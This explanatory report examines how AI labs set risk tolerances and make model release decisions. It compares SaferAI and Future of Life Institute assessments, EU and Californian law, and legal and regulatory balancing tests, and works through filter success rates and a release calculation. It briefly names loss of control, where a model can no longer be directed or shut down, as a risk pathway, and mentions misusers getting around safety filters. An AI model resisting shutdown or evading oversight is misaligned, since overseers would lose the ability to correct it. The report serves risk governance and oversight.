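Stelling, Murray and their co-authors carried out the assessment at SaferAI, a nonprofit that promotes AI risk management. They scored the policies of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Scores range from 0%, when a policy does not mention the subject, to 100%. A firm commitment scores higher than a phrase like "we may consider".

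For full marks on the risk tolerance criteria, a company must state the most risk it will accept, as a combination of severity and probability, and explain how it chose that level. It must also turn the tolerance into pairs of measurable conditions. For example, if a model scores above 60% on a virology test, its filters must stop 99% of attacks. The company should also show that meeting the second condition in each pair keeps the risk below its stated tolerance.

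| Company | Overall | Risk analysis and evaluation | Setting a risk tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | under 10% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 16% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | 22% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | under 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | 13% |
| Median of all 12 | 18% | 17% | under 10% |

No company stated a tolerated probability. OpenAI scored 10% on that criterion because its definition of severe harm specifies the size of the harm but not the probability it would tolerate. No company described a process for setting its tolerance either. A company that matched its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54% overall but only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, so the labs have less to learn from one another on this subject.

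Stelling and colleagues argue that a company without a stated risk tolerance still has one, implied by its choice of safeguards. If a lab releases a model whose filters stop 95% of attacks, it has accepted the risk from the other 5%. Outsiders can't easily criticise that choice because the lab never stated it.

The scores are limited because they measure what companies promised, not what they did. The criteria also come from a framework whose lead author worked on the assessment. The assessment discloses that SaferAI helped write the policy of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. Its finding that no company set a measurable limit for its safeguards looks wrong, or at least oddly worded, because xAI's one-in-20 rule seems to be such a limit. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) listed that rule in November 2025.

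Different assessors also reach different rankings. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The disagreement may partly reflect scope rather than noise, because AI Lab Watch also counted things such as safety research and published test results. Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI have all rewritten their policies since the assessment. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies' safety work more broadly, again put Anthropic first. Meta had risen from sixth to fourth, and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh with a failing grade.

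### Using a tolerated risk to set a capability level

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) is the main proposal for connecting probabilities to release decisions. It points out that labs had defined which models were too dangerous to release by their capabilities, without first stating how much risk they would tolerate. Its method has three steps.

1. **State the tolerated risk.** For example, a model must not raise the yearly chance of a cyberattack costing $10 billion by more than 0.1 percentage points.
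2. **Work out which capabilities would exceed it.** Analysts might conclude that a model would cross the line if it could break into a well-defended company network without human help.
3. **Use that capability as the release threshold.** Testers then check whether a new model can do this, and nobody has to estimate a probability again for each release.

A lab could skip the last two steps and estimate the risk of every model directly. Koessler and colleagues advise against relying mainly on this for now because the estimates are too unreliable. They also think regulators, rather than companies, should ultimately set the tolerated risk. Ziosi and colleagues point out that in aviation the Federal Aviation Administration, not the manufacturers, decides what rate of catastrophic accidents is tolerated.

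The indirect method makes the threshold open to argument. A critic can accept the 0.1 points but deny that breaking into a company network is the ability that matters. If a capability threshold were stated without its reasoning, the critic could only say that it seems too high.

A capability threshold can also go out of date even if the tolerated risk stays the same. A model that can break into today's networks may do less damage next year if companies improve their defences, while a weaker model may do as much damage if criminals become better organised. Someone would therefore have to repeat the second step from time to time. Ziosi and colleagues criticise capability thresholds for often neglecting such outside changes.

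Another proposal, by Raman and colleagues in 2025, covers more kinds of intolerable risk than weapons and cyberattacks. According to Ziosi and colleagues, it suggests thresholds for harms such as deception, discrimination and socioeconomic damage, and calls for a safety margin. These thresholds would cover harms that capability tests miss, such as a model treating job applicants unfairly. But some of these harms are hard to express as a probability multiplied by a severity. It would also be odd for a regulator to publish a tolerated rate of unlawful discrimination, since that would amount to permitting some of it.

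### SaferAI's risk models

To apply a limit on tolerated risk, analysts have to estimate the actual risk. SaferAI has developed a method for doing this and, according to Ziosi and colleagues, researchers have applied it in nine models of cyber risk. Analysts choose a representative scenario and break it into a sequence of events. They estimate how often each event happens without AI, use test results to estimate how much AI changes that, and combine the estimates.

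In one simplified scenario in the review, criminals use AI to send ransomware to small and medium-sized businesses. Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The figures below are invented.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 50 |
| Attacks per group each year | 20 | 30 |
| Attacks that succeed | 5% | 8% |
| Loss per successful attack | $200,000 | $200,000 |
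| Total yearly loss | $10 million | $24 million |

AI adds $14 million a year to the loss. It increases the number of attacks by 50% and makes each attack 1.6 times as likely to succeed, which together multiply the loss by 2.4.

The hardest step is getting from a test result to the figures in the right-hand column. A test can show that a model writes convincing phishing emails, which trick people into opening a malicious file, but not that 8% of attacks will succeed. An expert has to estimate that figure from the result, and two experts could disagree on it even if the test were perfect.

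The usual objection to such models, that nobody has base rates (records of how often something has happened before), is stronger for some risks than for others. For ransomware it is only partly true, because insurers and police have years of cases. A pandemic caused by an AI-assisted attack has never happened, but analysts know something about the steps, such as how often trained people fail at a laboratory procedure. Loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or shut down a model, has hardly any relevant history. The objection is therefore a good reason not to trust a single probability for every kind of risk, but it doesn't justify refusing to estimate the risk of ransomware.

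### From one in a thousand to a filter that stops 99%

A regulator could, for example, allow a company's models to add at most a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a catastrophe that kills at least 1,000 people.

1. **Divide the total among the pathways.** The regulator gives biological weapons 40% of the allowance, cyberattacks 40% and loss of control 20%. The share for biological weapons is 1 in 2,500 a year.
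2. **Apply a safety margin.** Because the estimates may be too low, the regulator halves this to 1 in 5,000, or 0.02%.
3. **Estimate the risk without safeguards.** Experts think that 20 groups a year would seek the model's help with a biological weapon, and that full help would give each group an extra 1 in 1,000 chance of success. The total is about 2% a year.
4. **Calculate what the safeguards must do.** They have to cut the risk from 2% to 0.02%, so they may fail against only one group in 100. They must stop 99%.

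As a formula:

Required success rate = 1 − tolerated risk / (safety margin × risk without safeguards).

In this case, that is 1 − 0.0004 / (2 × 0.02) = 99%. Anyone who accepts the inputs has to accept this result, however they interpret "sufficiently".

The inputs are hard to agree on. In its policy, Meta acknowledges "considerable divergence in expert opinion" about how AI capabilities will develop. This table shows how the result changes if experts disagree about one input, the extra chance of success that the model gives each group.

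| Extra chance of success | Yearly risk without safeguards | Safeguards must stop | With no safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 90% | 80% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 99% | 98% |
| 1 in 100 | about 20% | 99.9% | 99.8% |

If two estimates of the risk differ by a factor of 100, the acceptable failure rates for the safeguards differ by the same factor. A difference that large is realistic, since the top of Anthropic's own range for novel biological weapons was 400 times the bottom.

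The regulator also needs a rule for combining the experts' answers. Taking the middle of the three estimates gives a required rate of 99%. Averaging them gives an extra chance of 0.37% per group and a required rate of about 99.7%, because the most worried expert's estimate raises the average. Both rules are defensible, but a lab that chose between them after seeing the answers could pick the one its filters already met.

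Ziosi and colleagues warn that a numerical score can hide uncertainty and create "a false sense of precision". Publishing the whole table, rather than only the 99% figure, would avoid this. The table's range, from 90% to 99.9%, is wide but still settles some cases. A filter that stops 80% of groups fails on every row. One that stops 97% passes only if the most optimistic expert is right, so a reviewer would know which estimate to question.

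### Where the margin belongs

A safety margin of 2 works like the weighting factor that corrects for assessors who underestimate harm, and it can also count the same caution twice. Suppose a risk model multiplies five estimates, and the experts double each one to be safe. The result is already 32 times what the experts actually believe, and the official margin raises it to 64 times. It would be better to ask the experts for their honest estimates and apply the margin once, openly, at the end.

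The calculation also shows that a tolerated probability can differ greatly from a test score. The 99% applies to groups, and a determined group will try more than once. If it makes 50 independent attempts, a filter must stop 99.98% of attempts to have a 99% chance of stopping them all. Under xAI's old limit, a filter could let through nearly 5% of attempts, and at that rate the group would get at least one answer about 92% of the time. This comparison overstates the risk in some ways, because a single answer rarely gives anyone a weapon and a company can ban a suspicious user after a few attempts, but it also understates it because a trick that works once will often work again.

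Ziosi and colleagues list as unresolved whether, once the allowance is divided among pathways, a company whose cyber risk is well below its share may use the remainder to accept more risk from biological weapons. Engineers in other fields sometimes permit such trades if the whole system stays at least as safe as before. This makes sense when the harms are of the same kind, such as deaths, but it is harder to justify when a lower risk of financial loss is used to offset a higher risk of death.

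Labs would also have to share an allowance. If ten companies were each allowed to add a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, together they could add about 1 in 100. Many labs now avoid this issue by measuring marginal risk, but they use different baselines, including human performance, their own previous model and their competitors' models. Unlike marginal risk, a fixed yearly total does not reset with each new model.

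A fixed limit of this kind ignores benefits, so it is not a balancing test, but it still implies a weighting factor. If the catastrophe would cost $100 billion, a 1 in 1,000 chance of it each year is an expected loss of $100 million a year. The limit is then equivalent to a k of 10 for a model that brings $1 billion in benefits a year, and a k of 100 for one that brings $10 billion. The implied margin is therefore larger for more useful models. A regulator could allow more risk for a more useful model, as the FDA does for drugs that treat fatal diseases, but it would also have to estimate the benefits.

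An easy way for a company to meet any of these numerical targets is to change an estimate. If the lab itself decides how many groups want a biological weapon, it can lower the figure from 20 to 10, and the required success rate falls from 99% to 98% without any improvement in the filters. This danger is greatest when the same company sets the limit, estimates the risk and runs the tests. If an outside body sets the limit and supplies the estimate of attackers, the company can no longer change the required success rate, though it can still train its model to pass a familiar test.

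### What European and Californian law ask for

The European Union already requires something close to a risk acceptance criterion. Its AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", and a company can show that it meets them by following the Code of Practice, which appeared in 2025. Under the Code, a company must:

- set criteria in advance for deciding whether each risk is acceptable, normally as measurable tiers of capability
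- include a safety margin
- go ahead only if it finds each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable
- otherwise add safeguards and assess the risk again, hold the model back or withdraw it
- explain in a report why it decided to proceed.

The margin must allow for three kinds of error. The model may become more capable after the assessment, for instance if someone connects it to better tools. Testers may have failed to draw out everything it can do. The safeguards may work less well than expected because users find ways around them.

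None of this requires a company to state a probability. The Code lets it describe a risk either as a range of percentages combined with a range of damage in euros or as a word such as "moderate". A company can therefore follow the required procedure and leave its threshold as vague as before.

OpenAI says in its Frontier Governance Framework, its policy under the Code, that it uses "measurable thresholds" for cyberattacks, but the middle tier describes a model that gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations" and includes no measurement. The framework's example of a safety margin is more concrete. OpenAI treats a model as having crossed a threshold if it can't rule that out. This covers mistakes in testing the model, but not failures of the safeguards. Google has a comparable buffer, an "alert threshold" meant to warn staff before a model reaches a critical level. Ziosi and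 colleagues find that labs often leave out safety margins when they apply their thresholds.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers could make the meaning of "acceptable" more precise over time, because an official who rejects a company's reasoning has to explain what was missing, though British nuclear inspectors have not always given such explanations.

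California law sets numerical thresholds for the size of a harm but not for its likelihood. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. How likely the incident must be depends on the word "material". OpenAI now uses two definitions of severe harm. Its Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, while its policy for California and Europe starts at just over 50 deaths, so an attack that killed 200 people would meet only the California and Europe definition.

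The law also requires large developers to publish a safety framework, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. A violation is much easier to show when a company has promised an answer rate below 5% and reaches 6% than when it has promised "acceptable" risk. This gives companies a reason to avoid numbers, though perhaps not a decisive one. xAI cited the Californian law in its December 2025 policy and still included both of its numerical limits, but removed them six months later.

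## What the cases have in common, and which features could transfer to AI release

Judges, regulators, ethics committees and AI labs build their tests from the same few parts. In the table, "leans towards" is the outcome that a margin favours, and the stated factor is any published figure for k.

| Test | Leans towards | Stated factor | Burden of proof | Default outcome | Who decides | Who reviews | Measured consistency |
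|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 403 | Admitting evidence | None | Side objecting | Admit | Trial judge | Appeal court, loosely | Lawyers disagreed widely about the same items |
| Rule 609, defendant's recent felony | Neither side | None | Prosecution | Exclude | Trial judge | Appeal court, if the defendant testifies | Not measured |
| Rule 609, old conviction | Excluding it | None | Side offering it | Exclude | Trial judge | Appeal court | 61 of 73 judges excluded the same conviction |
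| Preliminary injunction | Neither side in Posner's formula | k is 1 in the formula | Plaintiff | No order | Trial judge | Appeal court | Judges' figures for "substantial probability" varied widely |
| British safety law | Fitting the safety measure | 2, 3 or 10, in guidance | Employer | Fit the measure | Employer, then inspector | Courts | Not measured |
| Asylum | No weighing | None | Applicant | Refuse | Immigration judge | Appeal body | Grant rates from 5% to 88% in one court |
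| Research ethics | Neither side | None | Researcher | No study | Committee | Officials cannot reverse a refusal | Chairs split 66% to 27% on an allergy test |
| New drugs | Neither side | None | Company | No sale | FDA | Courts | Not measured |
| Asbestos, before 2016 | Milder rules | None | EPA | Stays on sale | EPA | Courts, closely | Not measured |
| OpenAI | Nothing to weigh against risk | None | Whoever wants to release | No release | Chief executive or delegate | Board | Not measured |
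| Anthropic | Neither side | None | Not stated | Not stated | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board, Trust, sometimes outsiders | Not measured |

Of these cases, only British safety law puts numbers on how far one side must outweigh the other, and those numbers come from regulators' guidance, not the statute. Nobody has measured how consistently inspectors apply them. Researchers have measured consistency only where decision-makers had no such numbers, and they mostly found wide disagreement. So there is no direct evidence that giving a number for the margin makes balancing decisions more consistent. The nearest evidence comes from American sentencing, where binding ranges, set in months, reduced the differences between judges' sentences.

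The burden of proof seems to work best when it falls on whoever holds the evidence. Employers and drug companies know their own hazards and must prove their case. The EPA, by contrast, had to prove its case about chemicals whose makers had little reason to test them. An AI lab knows far more about its model than anyone else, so the employer and drug company cases are better precedents than the EPA one.

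Under both labs' policies, only people who run or govern the company can stop a release beforehand. In most of the other rows, someone from another institution can block the action beforehand or reverse the decision later.

### A stated burden of proof

A lab could adopt this feature with a one-sentence rule that a model stays unreleased if the evidence is missing or evenly balanced. Drug approval is the best precedent, because a company can't sell a drug without trial results and so pays for the trials. The 2023 amendment to Rule 702 also lets readers tell from a written decision whether the judge put the burden of proof on the right side.

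Rule 609 shows that a burden of proof protects the public only if the person judging the evidence is willing to say it falls short. Prosecutors must show that a defendant's recent conviction is worth admitting, yet Bellin found that judges working through five unweighted factors came to admit such convictions routinely. OpenAI has a similar weakness, because the people who judge the case for release answer to the company's leadership.

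Anthropic would gain more from a stated burden of proof because its policy sets no default outcome. If its experts cannot agree whether a model's filters work, its two decision-makers may decide either way. Proposals for an industry-wide pause have the same gap. According to Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts grade nine AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of a coordinated pause. Neither has settled what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would judge whether those conditions had been met.

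Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, counts any reasonably foreseeable possibility of harm, even if the harm has never happened. A lab held to that standard could not meet the burden by pointing out that no model has yet caused a catastrophe.

### A stated factor or range

UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's views for pipeline operators, states the British test in one line and calls k the "disproportion factor". An employer can work out the answer in advance, and an inspector who disagrees must dispute the cost, the benefit or the factor.

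Britain's nuclear targets are the best argument against using numbers. Fingleton found that regulators lowered their radiation objectives in 2006 because average doses in the industry had fallen, although estimates of the danger had hardly changed. The same could happen with AI if one lab's filters improved from stopping 95% of attacks to stopping 99%, and a regulator then required 99% of everyone. The stricter requirement might be desirable if the danger justified it, but it would also give labs a reason to hide their best results.

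A range would avoid some of this rigidity. Suppose a lab commits to a factor between 2 and 10, depending on how easily it could undo the release. Reviewers could still disagree about a model whose benefit is five times its harm, but they would all have to refuse one at 1.5 times, and none could cite the factor as a reason to refuse one at 12 times.

The Future of Life Institute panel wants OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make their thresholds measurable and tie them to levels of risk. It asks Anthropic to replace "qualitative thresholds with quantitative and risk-tied ones". It says vague thresholds leave the public little chance to examine what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. The panel finished gathering evidence on June 3, before the Astra release and Anthropic's August report, but neither company has since published a figure for the risk it will accept.

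Each reviewer decides how much each indicator matters, so the panel itself does not use fixed weights. The Institute publishes the average but keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot measure how far the reviewers disagreed. It also publishes the numerical boundaries between letter grades. OpenAI's average is 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. The Index's table gives OpenAI a C, but a later passage calls it a C+. Readers can tell which grade is right only because both the score and the boundary are public.

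### A written record with alternatives

The asbestos case provides the strongest support for keeping a written record, because EPA's published figures let the Fifth Circuit see which parts of the ban were weakly justified and which alternatives the agency had never examined.

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, which applies a rule worded like Rule 403, defers more to judges who explain their reasoning on the record. If the judge weighed the evidence properly and explained the result, the court reverses only for a clear abuse of discretion. A judge who gives no explanation gets less deference, and one who skips the weighing gets none. In *United States v. Hursey* (2001), the judge had not explained his ruling, and the court overturned it because the testimony proved almost nothing.

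A board or outside reviewer could treat a lab the same way, accepting a well-explained judgement and otherwise reviewing the decision from scratch. This gives the lab an imperfect incentive to explain itself, because the military court may still uphold a correct ruling that a judge reached for the wrong reasons. Similarly, a release decision that was right by luck could still stand even if the lab recorded its reasoning poorly.

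British nuclear safety cases show how a written record can go wrong. The UK government calls them "excessively detailed" and wants short, practical documents that operators use themselves. Fingleton warns that people can excuse a bad outcome by pointing to an excellent process. Comparing alternatives can also waste effort. When inspectors pressed Hitachi-GE to change how its reactor handled spent fuel, some of the alternatives they proposed would have increased the risk.

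This feature should transfer if the record is short and the alternatives are realistic. In its long February report, Anthropic weighed only one alternative, which was leaving the frontier. A reviewer would have learned more about the decision from one page comparing full release, release to vetted users and a three-month delay.

### Independent scores before discussion

Partridge and Eldridge were able to see how much federal judges disagreed because each judge sentenced the same offenders alone. If the judges had met first and reported one sentence per case, the study would not have shown their disagreement. A lab could preserve the same information about its experts by recording their separate estimates before they meet, which would take a few hours per release.

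Agreement among experts who score separately may not mean the process is working. Immigration judges agreed more on asylum cases in 2026 because nearly all of them were refusing nearly everyone. Separate scoring can also miss something that only one expert knows, so the experts still need to talk and then score again.

Separate scoring may improve accuracy only slightly, because colleagues tend to make the same errors. An estimator from another organisation would probably help more than an extra colleague. Such people are hard to find, since the Future of Life Institute panel concluded that almost no company gets a truly independent review of its safety tests, partly because developers often pay the testers. The main benefit of separate scoring is that a reviewer can see where the scorers disagree and ask about it.

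### A reviewer who can overturn the decision

In *United States v. Berry* (2005), a military judge let a witness testify that Berry had done something similar to him eight years before the alleged offence. The Army's appeal court upheld the ruling, but the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces overturned it because the judge had not weighed the evidence adequately. The higher court did the weighing itself and found that the testimony should have been excluded. It corrected the mistake because it was willing to examine the judge's reasoning.

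The asbestos case also shows a drawback of strict review. After losing in court, EPA did not try such a ban again until Congress rewrote the law. A lab facing equally strict review might hold back useful models.

The labs' policies differ on who makes the final decision. The Future of Life Institute panel wants OpenAI to "Remove leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group". The panel could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind can stop a release without the executives' agreement. It found that Meta's framework gives the board no power over deployment and that xAI's names no decision-maker.

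Removing leadership's power to override the group at OpenAI would be worthwhile, but it would not make the group independent. When members' one-year terms ended, leadership could still replace those who had refused too often. Longer terms and some outside members would make the change more effective. The change could also cover only refusals, so that leadership could still hold back a model the group had approved but could not release one it had refused. An ethics committee's refusal is already final in this way.

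Governments can already overturn some releases. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension within days, citing national security. The order shows that an outside body can act quickly, but it makes release decisions more predictable only if the department also explains what would have been safe enough.

### Where a lab differs from a court

Trial judges make many small rulings, and over thousands of trials, mistakes that favour one side partly offset mistakes that favour the other. But nothing offsets a single AI release that leads to a catastrophe, so courts can tolerate far more noise in Rule 403 rulings than the public should tolerate in decisions about releasing the most dangerous models.

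The small number of releases also makes inconsistency hard to measure. The study of asylum judges could compare two judges with more than 100 similar cases each. If two review panels each decided a different set of ten releases, luck alone could separate their approval rates by about 45 percentage points. Giving both panels the same files from past releases would work much better, because even a few shared cases can reveal how their reasoning differs.

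Courts also rely on opponents to raise alternatives and find errors. Old Chief's lawyers offered the safer substitute for his criminal record, and asbestos companies had a strong reason to look for errors in EPA's figures. No one inside an AI lab has a litigant's stake in opposing a release. A lab could pay a team to argue against release, but the team would still work for the lab. A British safety inspector is a better example for labs to follow than a judge, because the inspector asks what more a company could do without waiting for an opponent to raise it.

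The analogy is still useful even though a lab profits from release, because employers and drug companies also judge their own products first. ONR ignores whether an operator can afford a safety measure, and a release test could likewise ignore the lab's need for revenue. It could still count the danger that users will switch to a less careful rival, since that is a risk to the public. The test should not add revenue to the value users place on the model, because that value already includes what they pay. If users would pay up to $3 billion for a model and the lab charges them $2 billion, the benefit is $3 billion, not $5 billion.

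The benefit side of a release decision is also much broader than in British safety law, which has weighed the safety gained from the next precaution against its cost. That law may be moving closer to the labs' problem, since the UK government plans to let the nuclear regulator, ONR, consider national security, climate and economic growth. Counting more benefits makes the assessment more complete, but it also gives a company more ways to justify a risk.

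Irreversibility depends on how the lab releases the model. A lab can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, as the Fable 5 suspension showed, but it cannot recall published weights or undo an attack. Injunction law offers the best lesson on irreversibility, because judges count only harm that a later payment cannot repair. A lab could apply a small irreversibility factor to a trial with vetted users and a large one to publishing weights.

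AI release decisions should not adopt Rule 403's margin. The rule admits evidence when the balance is in doubt, and Lewis objects to this even in criminal trials. Applied to AI, it would allow a model's release unless someone proved that the harm substantially outweighed the benefit. The burden of proof, the record of alternatives and the separate estimates can transfer despite these differences, because none of them depends on having many cases or an opposing party.

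### The case for leaving labs discretion

The evidence about AI changes quickly. OpenAI had to retire both of its tests for High cyber capability, so a regulator who had committed to a fixed set of tests a year earlier would have been measuring the wrong things.

Outside reviewers also know less, as the dispute over Hitachi-GE's reactor showed. Fingleton adds that the system punishes regulators for failure but cannot reward them for success. An official will face an inquiry for approving a model that criminals later use, but probably not for delaying one that would have helped find a new drug. Reviewers may therefore err towards refusal, even if labs tend to err towards release.

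These are good reasons to let labs choose their tests and interpret the results, but weaker reasons to let them choose the standard after seeing the results. The companies' record doesn't support giving them that second power. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that a Future of Life Institute panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause.

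A reasonable compromise would give labs wide discretion over evidence but require them to publish their standard and give written reasons. A lab could still change its standard, but only for models it had not yet begun to assess. Under this rule, Anthropic could have redefined its threshold for automated research in July without affecting the August report.

### One release decision, made twice

Suppose a lab wants to release a model that it runs on its own computers. The main danger is that criminals will use it for a cyberattack costing $50 billion. In tests, its filters let through 5% of serious attempts at misuse. Three experts have studied the evidence and hold these beliefs about a full release.

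| | Extra chance of the attack each year | Expected harm each year | Benefit to users each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.4% | $0.2 billion | $4 billion |
| Expert 2 | 0.8% | $0.4 billion | $3 billion |
| Expert 3 | 2.4% | $1.2 billion | $2 billion |
| Average | 1.2% | $0.6 billion | $3 billion |

Both sides leave out what would happen anyway, such as attacks that criminals could carry out with existing models.

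Under the "risks are justified by benefits" test, the experts meet without writing anything down. Expert 1, the most senior, speaks first and calls the risk low. Expert 3 worries that attackers will keep trying until an attack succeeds, but does not press the point. The chief executive signs a report concluding that the risks are low and the benefits justify them, and the lab releases the model.

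The decision may well be right, since the average benefit is five times the average harm. A reviewer can check that the correct person signed the report and that it describes the tests accurately, but cannot see that one expert's estimate of the expected harm was six times another's.

**Under a stated test.** Before assessing the model, the lab publishes a rule:

Release only if benefit > 3 × 2 × expected harm.

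The 2 is a safety margin, because tests tend to miss some of what a model can do. The 3 is the weighting factor, because the victims of an attack would not be the people who profit from the release. Whoever proposes the release bears the burden of proof. The experts write down their estimates before they meet, the lab uses the averages, and the record must cover at least three options.

| Option | Benefit each year | Expected harm each year | Harm × 6 | Result |
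|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone now | $3 billion | $0.6 billion | $3.6 billion | Refuse |
| Release to vetted users | $1 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.6 billion | Allow |
| Release to everyone after improving the filters | $3 billion | $0.48 billion | $2.88 billion | Allow |

The lab can now calculate how much its filters must improve. A full release passes if the expected harm is below $0.5 billion. If harm is proportional to the share of attempts that get through, that share must be below about 4.2%. The lab releases the model to vetted users, spends three months reducing the share to 4%, and then releases the model to everyone.

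On the average estimates, an immediate full release has a net benefit of $2.4 billion a year, and the smaller, vetted release has $0.9 billion. Choosing the vetted release for three months out of caution therefore costs about $375 million in net benefit. Someone who thinks k should be 1 would call this a mistake, and could use the published figures to calculate how large it was.

| What a reviewer asks | "Justified by benefits" | Stated test |
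|---|---|---|
| What happens if nobody can estimate the harm? | Unclear | The model stays unreleased |
| How close was the decision? | Unknown | Benefit was 5 times the harm and had to be more than 6 |
| Did the experts disagree? | Unknown | Yes, from 0.4% to 2.4% |
| Did the lab consider a smaller release? | Only if the report mentions it | Yes |
| Are the estimates correct? | Cannot check | Can challenge each one, but not settle it |

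The result still depends heavily on judgement. With a weighting factor of 2 instead of 3, the model would have passed at once. It would also have passed if the lab had used the middle estimates instead of the averages. Both choices are defensible, so the lab has to make them before it sees the experts' figures.

Expert 3's estimate also decides the result. If that expert had put the extra chance of an attack below 1.8%, the full release would have passed. The lab should keep both the original and the revised figures so that a reviewer can look carefully at any change the expert made after the meeting. The lab should not choose all three experts itself, because it could pick people likely to give low estimates.

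A lab could narrow the range by running a human uplift trial, a controlled experiment that measures how much a model helps people do something harmful. The Future of Life Institute panel found that no company had run one on the flagship models it assessed, so experts have to guess this effect from other tests. For similar reasons, HSE does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as the only argument for leaving out a safety measure. A lab could likewise let its decision-makers refuse to release a model that passes the calculation, as long as they record why.
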